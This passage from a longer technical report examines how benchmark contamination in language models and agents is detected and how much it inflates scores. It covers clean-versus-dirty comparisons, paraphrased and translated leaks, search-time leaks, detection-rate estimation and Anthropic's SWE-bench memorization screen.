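On HellaSwag, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 9.5 points higher on the not-clean examples than on the clean ones. The not-clean examples were 26% of the benchmark, so overlap raised the overall score by an estimated 2.5 points. The estimate for MMLU-Humanities is 3.1 points. Meta's developers thought that the larger model had benefited more than the 7-billion-parameter one. Measured in points, it did on MMLU-Humanities, where the smaller model's estimated gain was 2.1, but not on HellaSwag, where the smaller model's was 2.8.

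The estimate depends heavily on the cut-off. In an invented benchmark of 200 examples, 80 leaked in part. The model solves 80% of the leaked examples and 50% of the others, so it scores 62% overall. The last column divides the gain by the standard error of the clean score, as Singh and colleagues do.

| Examples flagged | Clean examples | Clean score | Estimated gain | Gain ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
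| All 80 leaked ones | 120 | 50% | 12 points | 2.7 |
| Only 8 of the leaked ones | 192 | 61.25% | 0.75 points | 0.2 |
| All 80 leaked ones and 60 others | 60 | 50% | 12 points | 1.9 |

If the cut-off is too high, most of the leaked examples stay in the clean group and raise its score, so the estimated gain from overlap almost disappears. If the cut-off is too low, the estimate can still be right, but the clean group is smaller and its score is less certain.

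### Choosing the cut-off by its effect on scores

Singh and colleagues used this dependence to develop the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM), which compares overlap measures. They reasoned that a useful measure should flag the examples on which a model has an unfair advantage. For each measure, they lowered the cut-off step by step and plotted the estimated gain against the share of the benchmark flagged. If the line rises, the newly flagged examples probably helped the model, but if it falls, they are probably false alarms. They then chose the cut-off with the largest ratio of gain to standard error.

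They applied this to 13 benchmarks and seven models that are now old, four from the first Llama family and three from Pythia. That gives 91 model-benchmark pairs. They found a significant gain in 54 pairs when they scored each example by its longest match, 37 when they used the share of n-grams, 36 with the share of tokens, and 33 with a version of Llama 2's method. On GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, they found gains only with the longest match, and only for the Llama models.

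These tests produced the best cut-offs of 4% to 40% and the case for using runs of eight tokens. On PIQA, for example, 67.9% of the examples had some overlap when measured with runs of eight, compared with 33.8% with runs of ten, and the additional examples also contributed to the gain. Ignoring runs that occurred only once in the training data made the results worse, so even a single occurrence seemed to matter.

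Some of the estimated gains were large, such as about 25 points on BigBenchHard and 18 on HumanEval for the 65-billion-parameter Llama model. Singh and colleagues conclude that many earlier reports underestimated contamination because their measures missed too many examples. Larger models often gained more, but the smaller Llama models gained more on HellaSwag, PIQA and TriviaQA. The researchers suggest that the larger models had less to gain on these tests because they already did so well.

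The exact size of these gains is uncertain because choosing the cut-off that makes the effect look strongest tends to exaggerate it. Singh and colleagues also warn that searching over unsuitable measures could simply select easy examples. A developer with a large benchmark could choose the cut-off on half of the examples and measure the gain on the other half.

ConTAM also can't show that a leak had no effect, because it counts flagged examples that show no gain as false alarms. Singh and colleagues studied only pretrained models, so their cut-offs may not suit a model fine-tuned on a few thousand trajectories.

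### High overlap without a gain

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its next family of models, largely follows these recommendations. Meta scored each example by the share of its tokens inside matching 8-grams, and for each benchmark chose the cut-off that gave the largest significant gain across three model sizes. The last column below shows the largest model's gain divided by the share of examples flagged, which equals the difference between its scores on flagged and clean examples.

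| Benchmark | Share flagged | Gain, 8B model | Gain, 70B model | Gain, 405B model | Flagged minus clean, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 14.7 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 | 16.8 |
| BigBenchHard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 |

Natural Questions and PIQA have about the same share of flagged examples, but the largest model's gain is ten times as large on PIQA. A contamination percentage is therefore a poor guide to how much a score is inflated. For SQuAD and MATH, low cut-offs flagged many examples, but there was no gain. Meta's developers suggest that either the overlap did not help or longer matching runs would give a better estimate.

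The 41-point gain on BigBenchHard should be read cautiously because it compares the full benchmark with only 5% of its examples. BigBenchHard mixes many kinds of reasoning problems, so if the clean examples come mostly from a few hard kinds, the gain could be large without any leak. On HumanEval, MBPP and MMLU, the method flagged so many examples that Meta's developers could not get a usable estimate.

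### When only part of a test example leaks

An overlap count for the instruction doesn't show whether the solution leaked with it. *Rethinking the effects of data contamination in Code Intelligence* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters for translating, writing and summarizing code. It compared four cases: only the input leaked, only the output leaked, both leaked in separate places, or both leaked as a pair.

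The researchers couldn't retrain the two large models, LLaMA and StarCoder, so they looked for leaked text in the models' published training data. For each case and task, they collected 100 examples and made a control version of each by renaming functions and variables, for instance changing "fieldName" to "fieldIdentifier". The controls had the same structure and difficulty, but the models had not seen them in that form. The researchers ran every comparison five times and tested the differences for significance.

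Only paired leaks raised the scores. On average, they increased BLEU by 13.41% and METEOR by 7.39%. BLEU measures how many short runs of text an answer shares with the reference answer, and METEOR is a similar measure that also accepts synonyms. When only the input had leaked, LLaMA's BLEU score for translating Java into C# was 71.47 on the leaked examples and 72.11 on the renamed ones. This helps to rule out the possibility that the paired result arose because models do worse with unfamiliar names, since the renamed examples should then have scored lower here too.

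The finding conflicts with the GPT-2 experiment in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, where adding only the test inputs raised the average SQuAD score slightly. Yang and colleagues object that the earlier researchers compared averages from three runs without a significance test. Their criticism is fair, but reading and coding tests may also differ, because the answer to a reading question often repeats words from the passage.

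For agents, leaking an instruction alone is probably much less harmful than leaking a successful trajectory, which contains both the instruction and a solution. A developer should therefore compare scores separately for examples where only the instruction leaked and examples where the solution leaked too. The 13.41% figure does not carry over to agents, because BLEU rewards similar wording, while an agent benchmark checks whether the task succeeded.

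Yang and colleagues also trained two small models from scratch with test data added. Even paired leaks had no significant effect after the models were extensively fine-tuned on other examples of the task. In GPT-2 without fine-tuning, contamination raised BLEU by 54.09% on average. The lack of a significant effect after fine-tuning is no reassurance for AgentTuning, because a leak in its trajectories would be in the fine-tuning data itself, with no later training to weaken it.

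How much contamination raises a score may also depend on how the model answers. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) compares models on SARA, a tax-law test, and estimates their contamination with a multiple-choice version of the test. On a task that asks whether a conclusion follows from a text, Gemini 3 Pro had an estimated contamination of about 90% and scored 94.85% when answering directly, while GPT-4.1 had about 30% and scored 85.66%. When models instead translated the problem into the logic language Prolog, contamination and score were only weakly related. Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.80%, and Claude Sonnet 4, with low estimated contamination, scored 83.80%. The direct-answer result is only suggestive, because Gemini 3 Pro may be the stronger model. Comparing clean and dirty examples within one model avoids that problem.

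### Why small agent benchmarks defeat the test

The comparisons above use hundreds or thousands of examples, but AgentTuning's ALFWorld test has six dirty examples. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the standard error of its success rate on six examples is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 6), or about 20 points, so the usual 95% margin would be about 40 points in each direction.

At AgentTuning's actual success rate, Llama 2's test could not have detected a leak. AgentLM-70B succeeded on 43 of the 50 ALFWorld tasks (86%). The table shows the result that would most strongly suggest a leak, in which the agent succeeds on every example that is not clean and all seven failures are on clean examples.

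| Group | Examples | Successes | Score | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34 | 27 | 79.4% | −1.11 |
| Not clean | 16 | 16 | 100% | 1.61 |
| Not dirty | 44 | 37 | 84.1% | −0.36 |
| Dirty | 6 | 6 | 100% | 0.99 |

None of the four values reaches 2. If the seven failures were spread at random over the 50 tasks, the agent would have a 38% chance of succeeding on all six dirty tasks. For all four groups to pass, an agent would have to succeed on every dirty task and on less than 17% of the benchmark overall.

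WebShop has only three clean examples and one dirty one, which is too few for a reliable comparison. If the rewards for individual tasks have a standard deviation of 35 points, the mean of the three clean examples has a standard error of about 20 points. The other four tasks have no dirty examples to compare with the clean ones.

Combining the six tasks would make the test worse, because six of the seven dirty examples come from ALFWorld. Comparing all the dirty examples with all the others would mostly measure how ALFWorld differs from the other tasks.

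Matched pairs, like those Yang and colleagues made by renaming variables, are more promising. A developer could copy each dirty ALFWorld task and change the object or the room without making the task harder. If the agent succeeded on all six originals and failed on all six copies, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 64, assuming the originals and copies are equally hard. Six pairs can therefore detect a very strong effect, but not a moderate one.

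### The most that flagged examples can add

Even when the test fails, the counts give an upper limit on how much the dirty examples could have raised the score. On a benchmark of N examples, each example contributes at most 1/N to the average score, so d dirty examples can raise it by at most d/N. The increase reaches d/N only if the agent got full marks on every dirty example and would have scored zero on all of them without the leak.

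| Test | Limit for dirty examples | Limit for dirty and middle-band examples |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 6/50 = 12 points | 16/50 = 32 points |
| WebShop | 1/200 = 0.5 points | 197/200 = 98.5 points |
| All six, counting every example equally | 7/1,021 = 0.7 points | 293/1,021 = 28.7 points |

Removing 12 points from AgentLM-70B's ALFWorld score of 86% leaves 74%, so the dirty examples can't explain most of its rise from 6% after fine-tuning. They could explain its lead over GPT-4, which scored 78%. A developer with the results for individual examples could often lower the limit, because a dirty example that the agent failed adds nothing to the score. If the agent succeeded on only four of the six dirty examples, the limit would be 8 points.

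The 0.5-point limit for WebShop is valid only if none of the 196 middle-band examples leaked in a way that raised the score, which is another reason to read them. The calculation also leaves out any help that a leaked example gave on other test examples, such as practice with the same kind of task. This help is hard to separate from ordinary learning.

### Comparing the test with a fresh split

A developer can avoid labelling examples by comparing the agent's score on the official test with its score on new tasks of the same kind that were definitely not in the training data. If the official test leaked and the leak helped, the agent should score higher on it than on the new tasks.

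Song and colleagues ran an experiment with this structure on WebShop, but to measure difficulty rather than leaks. Training sets such as AgentInstruct contain mainly tasks that GPT-4 solved, so they may be easier than the test. To check whether AgentBank had this problem, they used 300 of its WebShop instances for training and held back another 50. They then tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on the held-back instances and the official test set, before and after fine-tuning.

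| Model | Training instances | Held-back instances | Official test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 16.2 | 16.5 | 16.0 |
| After fine-tuning on the 300 instances | 73.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |

The scores before fine-tuning are similar, which suggests that the three sets are about equally hard. After fine-tuning, the official score is only half a point above the held-back score. Leaks in those 300 instances therefore probably gave the agent no large advantage on the official test, though Song and colleagues did not draw that conclusion.

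The evidence is fairly weak because only 50 instances were held back. The agent scored 11 points higher on the training instances, which it had seen with their solutions, than on the held-back instances, so a complete leak might raise the score by about that much. If rewards have a standard deviation of 35 points and the official test has 200 instances, the difference between the official and held-back scores has a 95% margin of about 11 points. The experiment therefore can't confidently rule out even a leak of most of the test. Holding back 1,000 instances would reduce the margin to about 5 points, which could still hide a leak of nearly half the test.

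The new tasks also have to be as hard as the official ones. When Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with AgentInstruct, the agent did worse on the official test than on the held-back instances. They attribute this to GPT-4 having filtered out the harder tasks. Then a leak could raise the official score without raising it above the held-back score. ALFWorld is better suited to this approach because a developer can generate many new tasks from its instruction templates and check each one against the training data before using it.

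## Leaks that overlap counts miss

A clean label only means that the search found little matching text. The training data may still contain the test item in another form. The table gives four invented training texts, each related to the test instruction from earlier: *Find the small red mug in the kitchen, wash it in the sink and put it on the top shelf.*

| Form | Training text | Longest shared run |
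|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A little red mug is somewhere in the kitchen. Rinse it under the tap, then place it on the highest shelf. | 3 words |
| Translation | Such die kleine rote Tasse in der Küche, spül sie im Waschbecken ab und stell sie oben ins Regal. | 1 word |
| Changed details | Find the tall blue vase in the kitchen, wash it in the bath and put it on the low shelf. | 7 words |
| Solution alone | go to countertop 2, take mug 1, go to sink 1, clean mug 1, go to shelf 3, put mug 1 on shelf 3 | 1 word |

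If a match needs ten identical words in a row, the test example scores zero against all four texts. AgentTuning's looser rule, as worded, would match only the vase instruction, which is a different task. It would miss the paraphrase and the translation, even though both describe the test example's task.

A developer who searches the training data only for a benchmark's instructions will miss a solution that leaked without them. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that after developers delete a question from a training set, synthetic data and discussions of the question can remain.

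ALFWorld's paired templates produce paraphrases by design, so some of AgentTuning's 34 clean ALFWorld examples may share a goal with a training task. A developer can find these cases by reducing every instruction to its action, object and receptacle and comparing the results.

### Rephrased test items

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed how much such leaks can raise a score. They had a language model rewrite each test item until a contamination check no longer flagged it, then trained models on the rewritten test sets.

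| Test | Model | Original score | After training on rewritten test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

A 10-gram check detected none of the rewritten MMLU questions, in English or in Chinese translation. This was partly due to the rewriting procedure, which discards rewrites that a check can detect. The result shows that rewritten items can escape an overlap check, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

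Yang, Chiang and colleagues also found rewritten test items in existing training sets. For example, the MATH test set includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and its training set includes a problem about how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11. They found such matches for 79 of the 5,000 test problems. They also found rewritten versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by an OpenAI model. The CodeAlpaca result supports Zeng and colleagues' worry about tasks written by GPT-4, although Zeng's group was looking for identical instructions.

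In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates" in the training data of Olmo 3. A training item counts as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so an item that poses a broader task can also count. They searched all the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the pre-training data. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. They then measured the share of duplicate pairs that the usual checks would have removed.

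| Check | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4's 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All the checks they tried, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These rates are low partly because the definition is broad. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and many programmers have written one without seeing MBPP. Their code may help a model on the test even though it didn't leak from the benchmark.

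A search for closer rewordings finds far fewer. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that also accepts words with similar meanings and small insertions and deletions. The researchers used it to check 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks against 1.4 trillion tokens of web text. Exact matching labeled 338 questions dirty, and the softer search added 36. The researchers read those 36 and found 18 with slight rewording, sometimes only an added comma, 11 with changed numbers, and 7 false alarms. The tool compares text word by word, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States" and would miss most thorough paraphrases.

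### When the clean examples gain too

Semantic duplicates also make the comparison of clean and dirty scores less reliable. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles. The model scored 66.0% before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it scored 85.8% on the half with duplicates and 86.2% on the other half.

If a perfect check labeled the first half dirty and the second half clean, the estimated performance gain would be 86.0 − 86.2, or −0.2 points. But training on the duplicates raised the score by about 20 points. The method works only when a leak helps on the leaked example alone, and here it helped equally on the rest.

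The effect was smaller in a more realistic experiment. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They then trained three models on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR problems, half of those tested. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained without duplicates. This is still fairly heavy contamination, because the duplicates of all 125 problems together made up 5% of the training set.

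Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related benchmark next to the main one. If a model improves only on the main benchmark, that suggests it learned that test's kind of problem rather than a broader skill. Their comparison for MuSR was weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test.

### GPQA questions in a published training set

The developers of Soofi S, an open German and English model, accidentally trained it on test questions. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of their datasets was meant to hold paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks. Shortly after its release, outside readers found that it also contained paraphrases of GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, in English and machine-translated German, and the developers confirmed this.

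The mistake happened because the software that built the dataset selected files by name. GPQA has no training split, and its creators published all of the questions in a single file named "train" by default. The same error let in test items from three other benchmarks, none of which the developers had used to evaluate the model.

The leak did not stand out in the model's scores during training. The model's score on the hardest part of GPQA rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 during the later stage of training that included the leaked questions. Its HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points over the same period, so the GPQA rise looked normal. The leak's contribution to that rise is unknown.

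Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA results and removed the questions from the dataset. They now check every split against a list based on the benchmark's original publication. The list addresses the cause of the mistake. They also screen the final training data for shared n-grams, but this would probably have missed many of the paraphrases and nearly all of the German translations. People found this leak by reading the data, which they could do only because the developers had published it.

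### The unchecked pre-training corpus

AgentTuning's check covered only its own training set, and not the 2 trillion tokens of unreleased text on which Meta had pre-trained Llama 2.

Comparing a benchmark's release date with the date a model's training data ends narrows down what could have leaked. Meta stopped collecting Llama 2's pre-training data in September 2022. ALFWorld and WebShop were already public by then, so their instructions could be in the data. AgentBench appeared in 2023, after Llama 2's release, so the Operating System tasks that its developers wrote for it could not be in the data.

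The original Llama 2 model's low scores on ALFWorld and WebShop do not rule out a leak in pre-training. The model may have memorized test data but been unable to use it until fine-tuning taught it to issue valid actions.

Models can learn a lot of relevant information in pre-training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests this with BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions are meant to require long web searches. With all tools switched off, MiniMax M2.5 correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in at least one of four attempts. The average for six models was 26.1%. On new questions about obscure facts from the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2%. *LiveBrowseComp* points out that contamination is not the only reason for the BrowseComp scores, since a model with broad knowledge can answer a question it has never seen. The scores alone do not show how much of the result comes from contamination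 and how much from broad knowledge.

Open training data can also go unchecked. Spiesberger and colleagues found that one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. An overlap search should easily find exact copies, so the developers probably did not run one properly on that dataset. They have since corrected the error. A contamination report should list every stage of training and state which ones the developer searched.

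### Answers that a search tool returns

To detect answers that an agent found on the web during the test, a developer has to search the record of pages the agent retrieved.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) counts the cases in which three search agents from Perplexity retrieved a copy of the test question from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In the table, Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge, and SimpleQA tests short factual answers.

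| Test | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 84 of 2,500 | 86 of 2,497 | 80 of 2,379 |
| SimpleQA | 52 of 4,326 | 48 of 4,326 | 43 of 4,326 |
| GPQA (four attempts per question) | 42 of 1,792 | 34 of 1,792 | 74 of 1,781 |

When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. These questions made up about 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam, so the effect on the whole score was at most about half a point. The counts don't include copies on other sites.

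Anthropic corrected two BrowseComp scores in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card after an improved check found more answers that agents had reached in unintended ways. For a team of agents, the check flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions, and 8 answers were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, the check found 3 more cases, which Anthropic marked wrong without a rerun, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

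BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so marking all 11 of the team's answers wrong would have lowered the score by 0.87 points. In the second run, the score fell by 0.24 points. Rerunning the flagged questions is therefore much more informative than counting them as failures.

In addition to the zeros mentioned earlier for 32 and 18 examples, *Agent2World* reports a zero for 101 examples from a third benchmark. For each example, its developers joined all the text that the searching agent had retrieved, split it at spaces, and looked for runs of ten tokens shared with the reference solution. They had already blocked several likely sources, including the benchmarks' own pages and the public code for some of the environments.

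Because the check splits text at spaces, it can miss copied code. `x=1` is one token and `x = 1` is three, so a copy with different spacing may not match. Renaming a variable that appears often would also break most runs of matching tokens. The zeros are good evidence against word-for-word copying from the retrieved pages but weaker evidence against adapted code. They do not cover solutions the model memorized in training.

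### What a zero is worth

The value of finding no leaks depends on how many leaks the check would have caught. If it catches each leak with probability *s*, and does so independently, the probability that it misses all of *k* leaks is

(1 − s)^k.

If there are five leaks, a check that catches half of all leaks has a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of missing all five, and a check that catches a fifth has a 33% chance (0.8⁵). The last column below gives the smallest number of leaks for which the check has less than a 5% chance of missing them all.

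| Share caught, s | One leak missed | All 5 missed | All 20 missed | Leaks that a zero makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.001% | Almost 0% | 2 or more |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% | 5 or more |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 1% | 14 or more |
| 6.5% | 93.5% | 71% | 26% | 45 or more |

The bottom row uses the highest rate that Spiesberger and colleagues measured for a single standard check. That rate may be too pessimistic for whole test items, because the check has several chances to catch an item with several duplicates. At *s* = 20%, 13 of the 50 examples in AgentTuning's ALFWorld test could have leaked even if the check found none, which could add up to 26 points to the score.

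Real leaks are often not independent. The GPQA questions entered the Soofi S data together, after the same process had paraphrased or translated them. A check that misses one will probably miss most of the others. In the extreme case, where the check catches either all five leaks or none, the probability of missing all of them is 1 − s, which is 50% instead of 3% for the better check and 80% instead of 33% for the worse one.

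### Planting known copies to estimate s

A developer can measure *s* by hiding known leaks in the data and counting how many the check finds:

1. Pick test examples at random.
2. Write several versions of each one, such as an exact copy, a paraphrase, a translation and the solution alone. Keep every version, whether or not the check can detect it.
3. Insert the versions into a separate copy of the training data, and never train a model on that copy.
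4. Run the usual check. If it includes reading the matches, the reader should not know which ones are planted.
5. For each kind of version, divide the number found by the number planted.

The developer should also include unrelated text pairs to measure false alarms. Yang, Chiang and colleagues tested their methods on 100 rephrased pairs and 100 random ones, which is a sensible size. Finding 10 of 20 planted paraphrases gives an estimate of 50% for the detection rate *s*, but with a 95% range from about 27% to 73%. Over that range, the probability of missing five independent leaks falls from 21% to 0.1%. Finding 50 of 100 narrows the range for *s* to about 40% to 60%.

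Each kind of leaked version, such as an exact copy or a translation, needs its own estimate of the detection rate. Suppose a developer plants equal numbers of exact copies and translations, and the check finds every exact copy but no translations. The average detection rate is 50%, which would suggest a 3% chance of missing five leaks. If all five are translations, the check is certain to miss them.

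### Added checks and their false alarms

Embedding search is the most common way to look for paraphrases. A model converts each text to a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The developer then retrieves the training texts closest to each test item. Yang, Chiang and colleagues compared this with a second method, in which GPT-4 checks whether the closest pairs are the same question. The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines the share of rephrased pairs it found with the share of flagged pairs that were in fact rephrased, and is 1 for a perfect method.

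| Method | Algebra, English | Algebra, Chinese | Sociology, English | Sociology, Chinese | US history, English | US history, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, first model | 0.985 | 0.179 | 0.985 | 0.020 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.985 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

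Embeddings worked well for some subjects and failed for others because no single similarity cut-off suits them all. A cut-off of 0.8 was reasonable for algebra but would miss rephrased sociology questions, while 0.4 would produce many false alarms in algebra. Templated instructions would make this worse in agent benchmarks, since "heat a mug" and "cool a mug" probably have very similar embeddings.

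A model judge solves part of this problem but makes mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues compared their judge, a Gemini model, with their own labels for 190 pairs. It recognized at least 96% of the equivalent or identical pairs and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the unrelated ones. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which one task only partly covered the other. A judge can also assess only the pairs that the embedding search retrieves. The closest training text was a duplicate for 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, while 75.9% had a duplicate among the 100 closest texts from each dataset.

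The work involved depends mainly on the size of the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 processors to embed 260 gigabytes of text. SoftMatcha 2's index for 1.4 trillion tokens takes up 21.6 terabytes and took 53.8 hours to build. AgentTuning's agent data is much smaller, with 1,866 trajectories and 1,021 test examples. Judging the ten closest trajectories for every test example would take 10,210 model calls. If almost none of the pairs were leaks and the judge wrongly flagged 5.5%, someone would have to read about 560 false alarms, or have a stronger model check them first, as Spiesberger and colleagues did.

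A canary string is a unique random code that a benchmark's creators put in every benchmark file in advance, so that developers can search their training data for it. The search takes very little compute, and the code almost never occurs by chance, though a page that only discusses the benchmark may quote it. The method fails when someone copies a question without the code, which is likely with paraphrases and translations. It also works poorly for trajectories, which normally record the instruction the agent received but not the file header, where the code would be.

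## Checking for leaks when the training data is closed

The developers of most leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it for matching n-grams and can only study the model's output. To look for signs that the model remembers the test examples, they usually compare its answer to each one with the benchmark's reference solution, score the pair, and flag the example if the score passes a cut-off.

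Much of this work concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent repairs real software. Each problem starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent reads the issue and the project's code from before the repair, then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The agent succeeds if the patched code passes hidden tests. The reference patch is the change the project's developers made, so it was public before the benchmark existed.

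### Similarity to the reference patch

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) applies a simple version of this check to its own benchmark of software tasks. It measures how closely each passing patch resembles the reference patch in two ways. The first is Jaccard similarity, the number of added lines that the two patches share divided by the number of distinct added lines across both. If each patch adds ten distinct lines and they share six, the similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. The second compares the patches as sequences of text. Both measures equal 1 for a perfect copy.

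| Task | Model | Jaccard similarity | Sequence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganizing code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Reorganizing code | GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Writing tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.16 to 0.18 |
| Writing tests | GPT-5.4 | 0.08 | 0.14 to 0.16 |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the agents wrote their solutions independently, but add that this does not prove the absence of contamination. They slightly understate the overlap by taking the first two Jaccard figures to mean that the patches share a third to a half of their lines. Two patches of equal length with a similarity of J share 2J/(1 + J) of their lines, which is 68% for Opus 4.6 and 52% for GPT-5.4. Even this higher overlap is weak evidence of memorization, because reorganizing code mostly means moving existing lines, and two programmers working separately would add many of the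 same ones.

The averages also don't rule out some copying. If one in ten of Opus 4.6's passing patches were identical to the reference, the mean similarity would still be the reported 0.51 if the others averaged 0.46. Raghavendra and colleagues say that copying would produce a cluster of patches near 1, so a chart of the individual scores would be more convincing than the mean.

A model can also get a low score if it remembers which file to change and how the repair works but writes the code in its own way. Its patch would look original, just as a paraphrased test question does in an n-gram search.

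### Anthropic's memorization screen

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to selected partners in April 2026, describes a more elaborate check on three versions of SWE-bench. Verified has 500 problems that engineers judged solvable, Multilingual uses nine programming languages, and Pro has harder problems. Anthropic can search its own training data and removes the test material it finds, but it still saw signs of memorization in all three. In one case, the model worked out, built and tested its own solution, then ended up with the exact helper functions of the reference patch.

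The screen works as follows:

1. Run each model on every problem several times. The models were Mythos Preview and two older ones, Claude Opus 4.6 and a Claude Sonnet model (the card names both Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6).
2. Have a Claude model, the auditor, compare each patch with the reference and estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model memorized it. The auditor looks for signs such as identical code where other approaches were possible, or distinctive comments. Anthropic tells it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce.
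3. Run a second check that flags patches whose comments repeat much of the reference's wording.
4. Flag a problem if any attempt by any of the models looks memorized, and drop it for all of them.
5. Recalculate every model's score on the remaining problems.
6. Repeat this for cut-offs across the whole range of the auditor's scores.

Anthropic set its reference cut-off at 0.7, low enough to catch many suspicious cases. This cut-off removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. The last column below subtracts 3.5 points from each lead on the full benchmark to show the smallest lead that could remain.

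| Benchmark | Problems screened | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Full lead | Smallest lead at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| Multilingual | 297 | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Pro | 731 | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |

Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every cut-off, apart from random swings once fewer than about 30 problems remained. Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement, and adds that the model improved on internal benchmarks that were in no training data. The internal results could be stronger evidence, but the card's discussion of contamination does not name those benchmarks or give their scores.

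Step 4 compares every model on the same problems, but it has two side effects. The first is that false alarms accumulate. If the auditor wrongly flagged 1% of attempts at random, and three models each made five attempts, it would flag 14% of the problems even if no model had memorized any of them. Real false alarms would probably cluster on problems with one obvious fix, so the total would be lower.

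Anthropic also calls step 4 conservative, meaning unfavourable to Mythos Preview, because it removes problems that an older model may have memorized, but this reasoning is doubtful. Suppose an older model solves 80 problems out of 100 and a newer one solves the same 80 plus 13 more. Dropping five that both solved but only the older one had memorized increases the newer model's lead from 13 percentage points to 13.7. The step is unfavourable to the newer model only when it drops problems that the newer model solved and the older one did not.

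Dropping problems can also change a benchmark's difficulty. As Anthropic relaxed the filter and put flagged problems back, the two older models' scores fell, so the flagged problems were harder for them. Mythos Preview's score stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the flagged problems. But a more capable model would also do better on hard problems, so its smaller lead after filtering does not show how many points came from memory.

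### Objections to the screen

*Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a blog post about the later Claude Opus 4.7, criticizes how Anthropic reported its results. Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. As *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* points out, a footnote to Anthropic's announcement said that some problems showed signs of memorization, but Anthropic did not identify them and still used the 64.3% figure. The footnote said only that the improvement over Opus 4.6 held without those problems. (Raghavendra and colleagues describe Anthropic as leaving the flagged problems out of its headline scores, which does not fit this wording.)

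The criticism is fair for comparisons between companies. Anthropic's screen compared Claude models with each other, so it cannot show whether a lead over GPT-5.5 would remain if the flagged problems were removed. If Anthropic published the list of those problems, anyone with both models' results for each problem could recalculate their scores without them.

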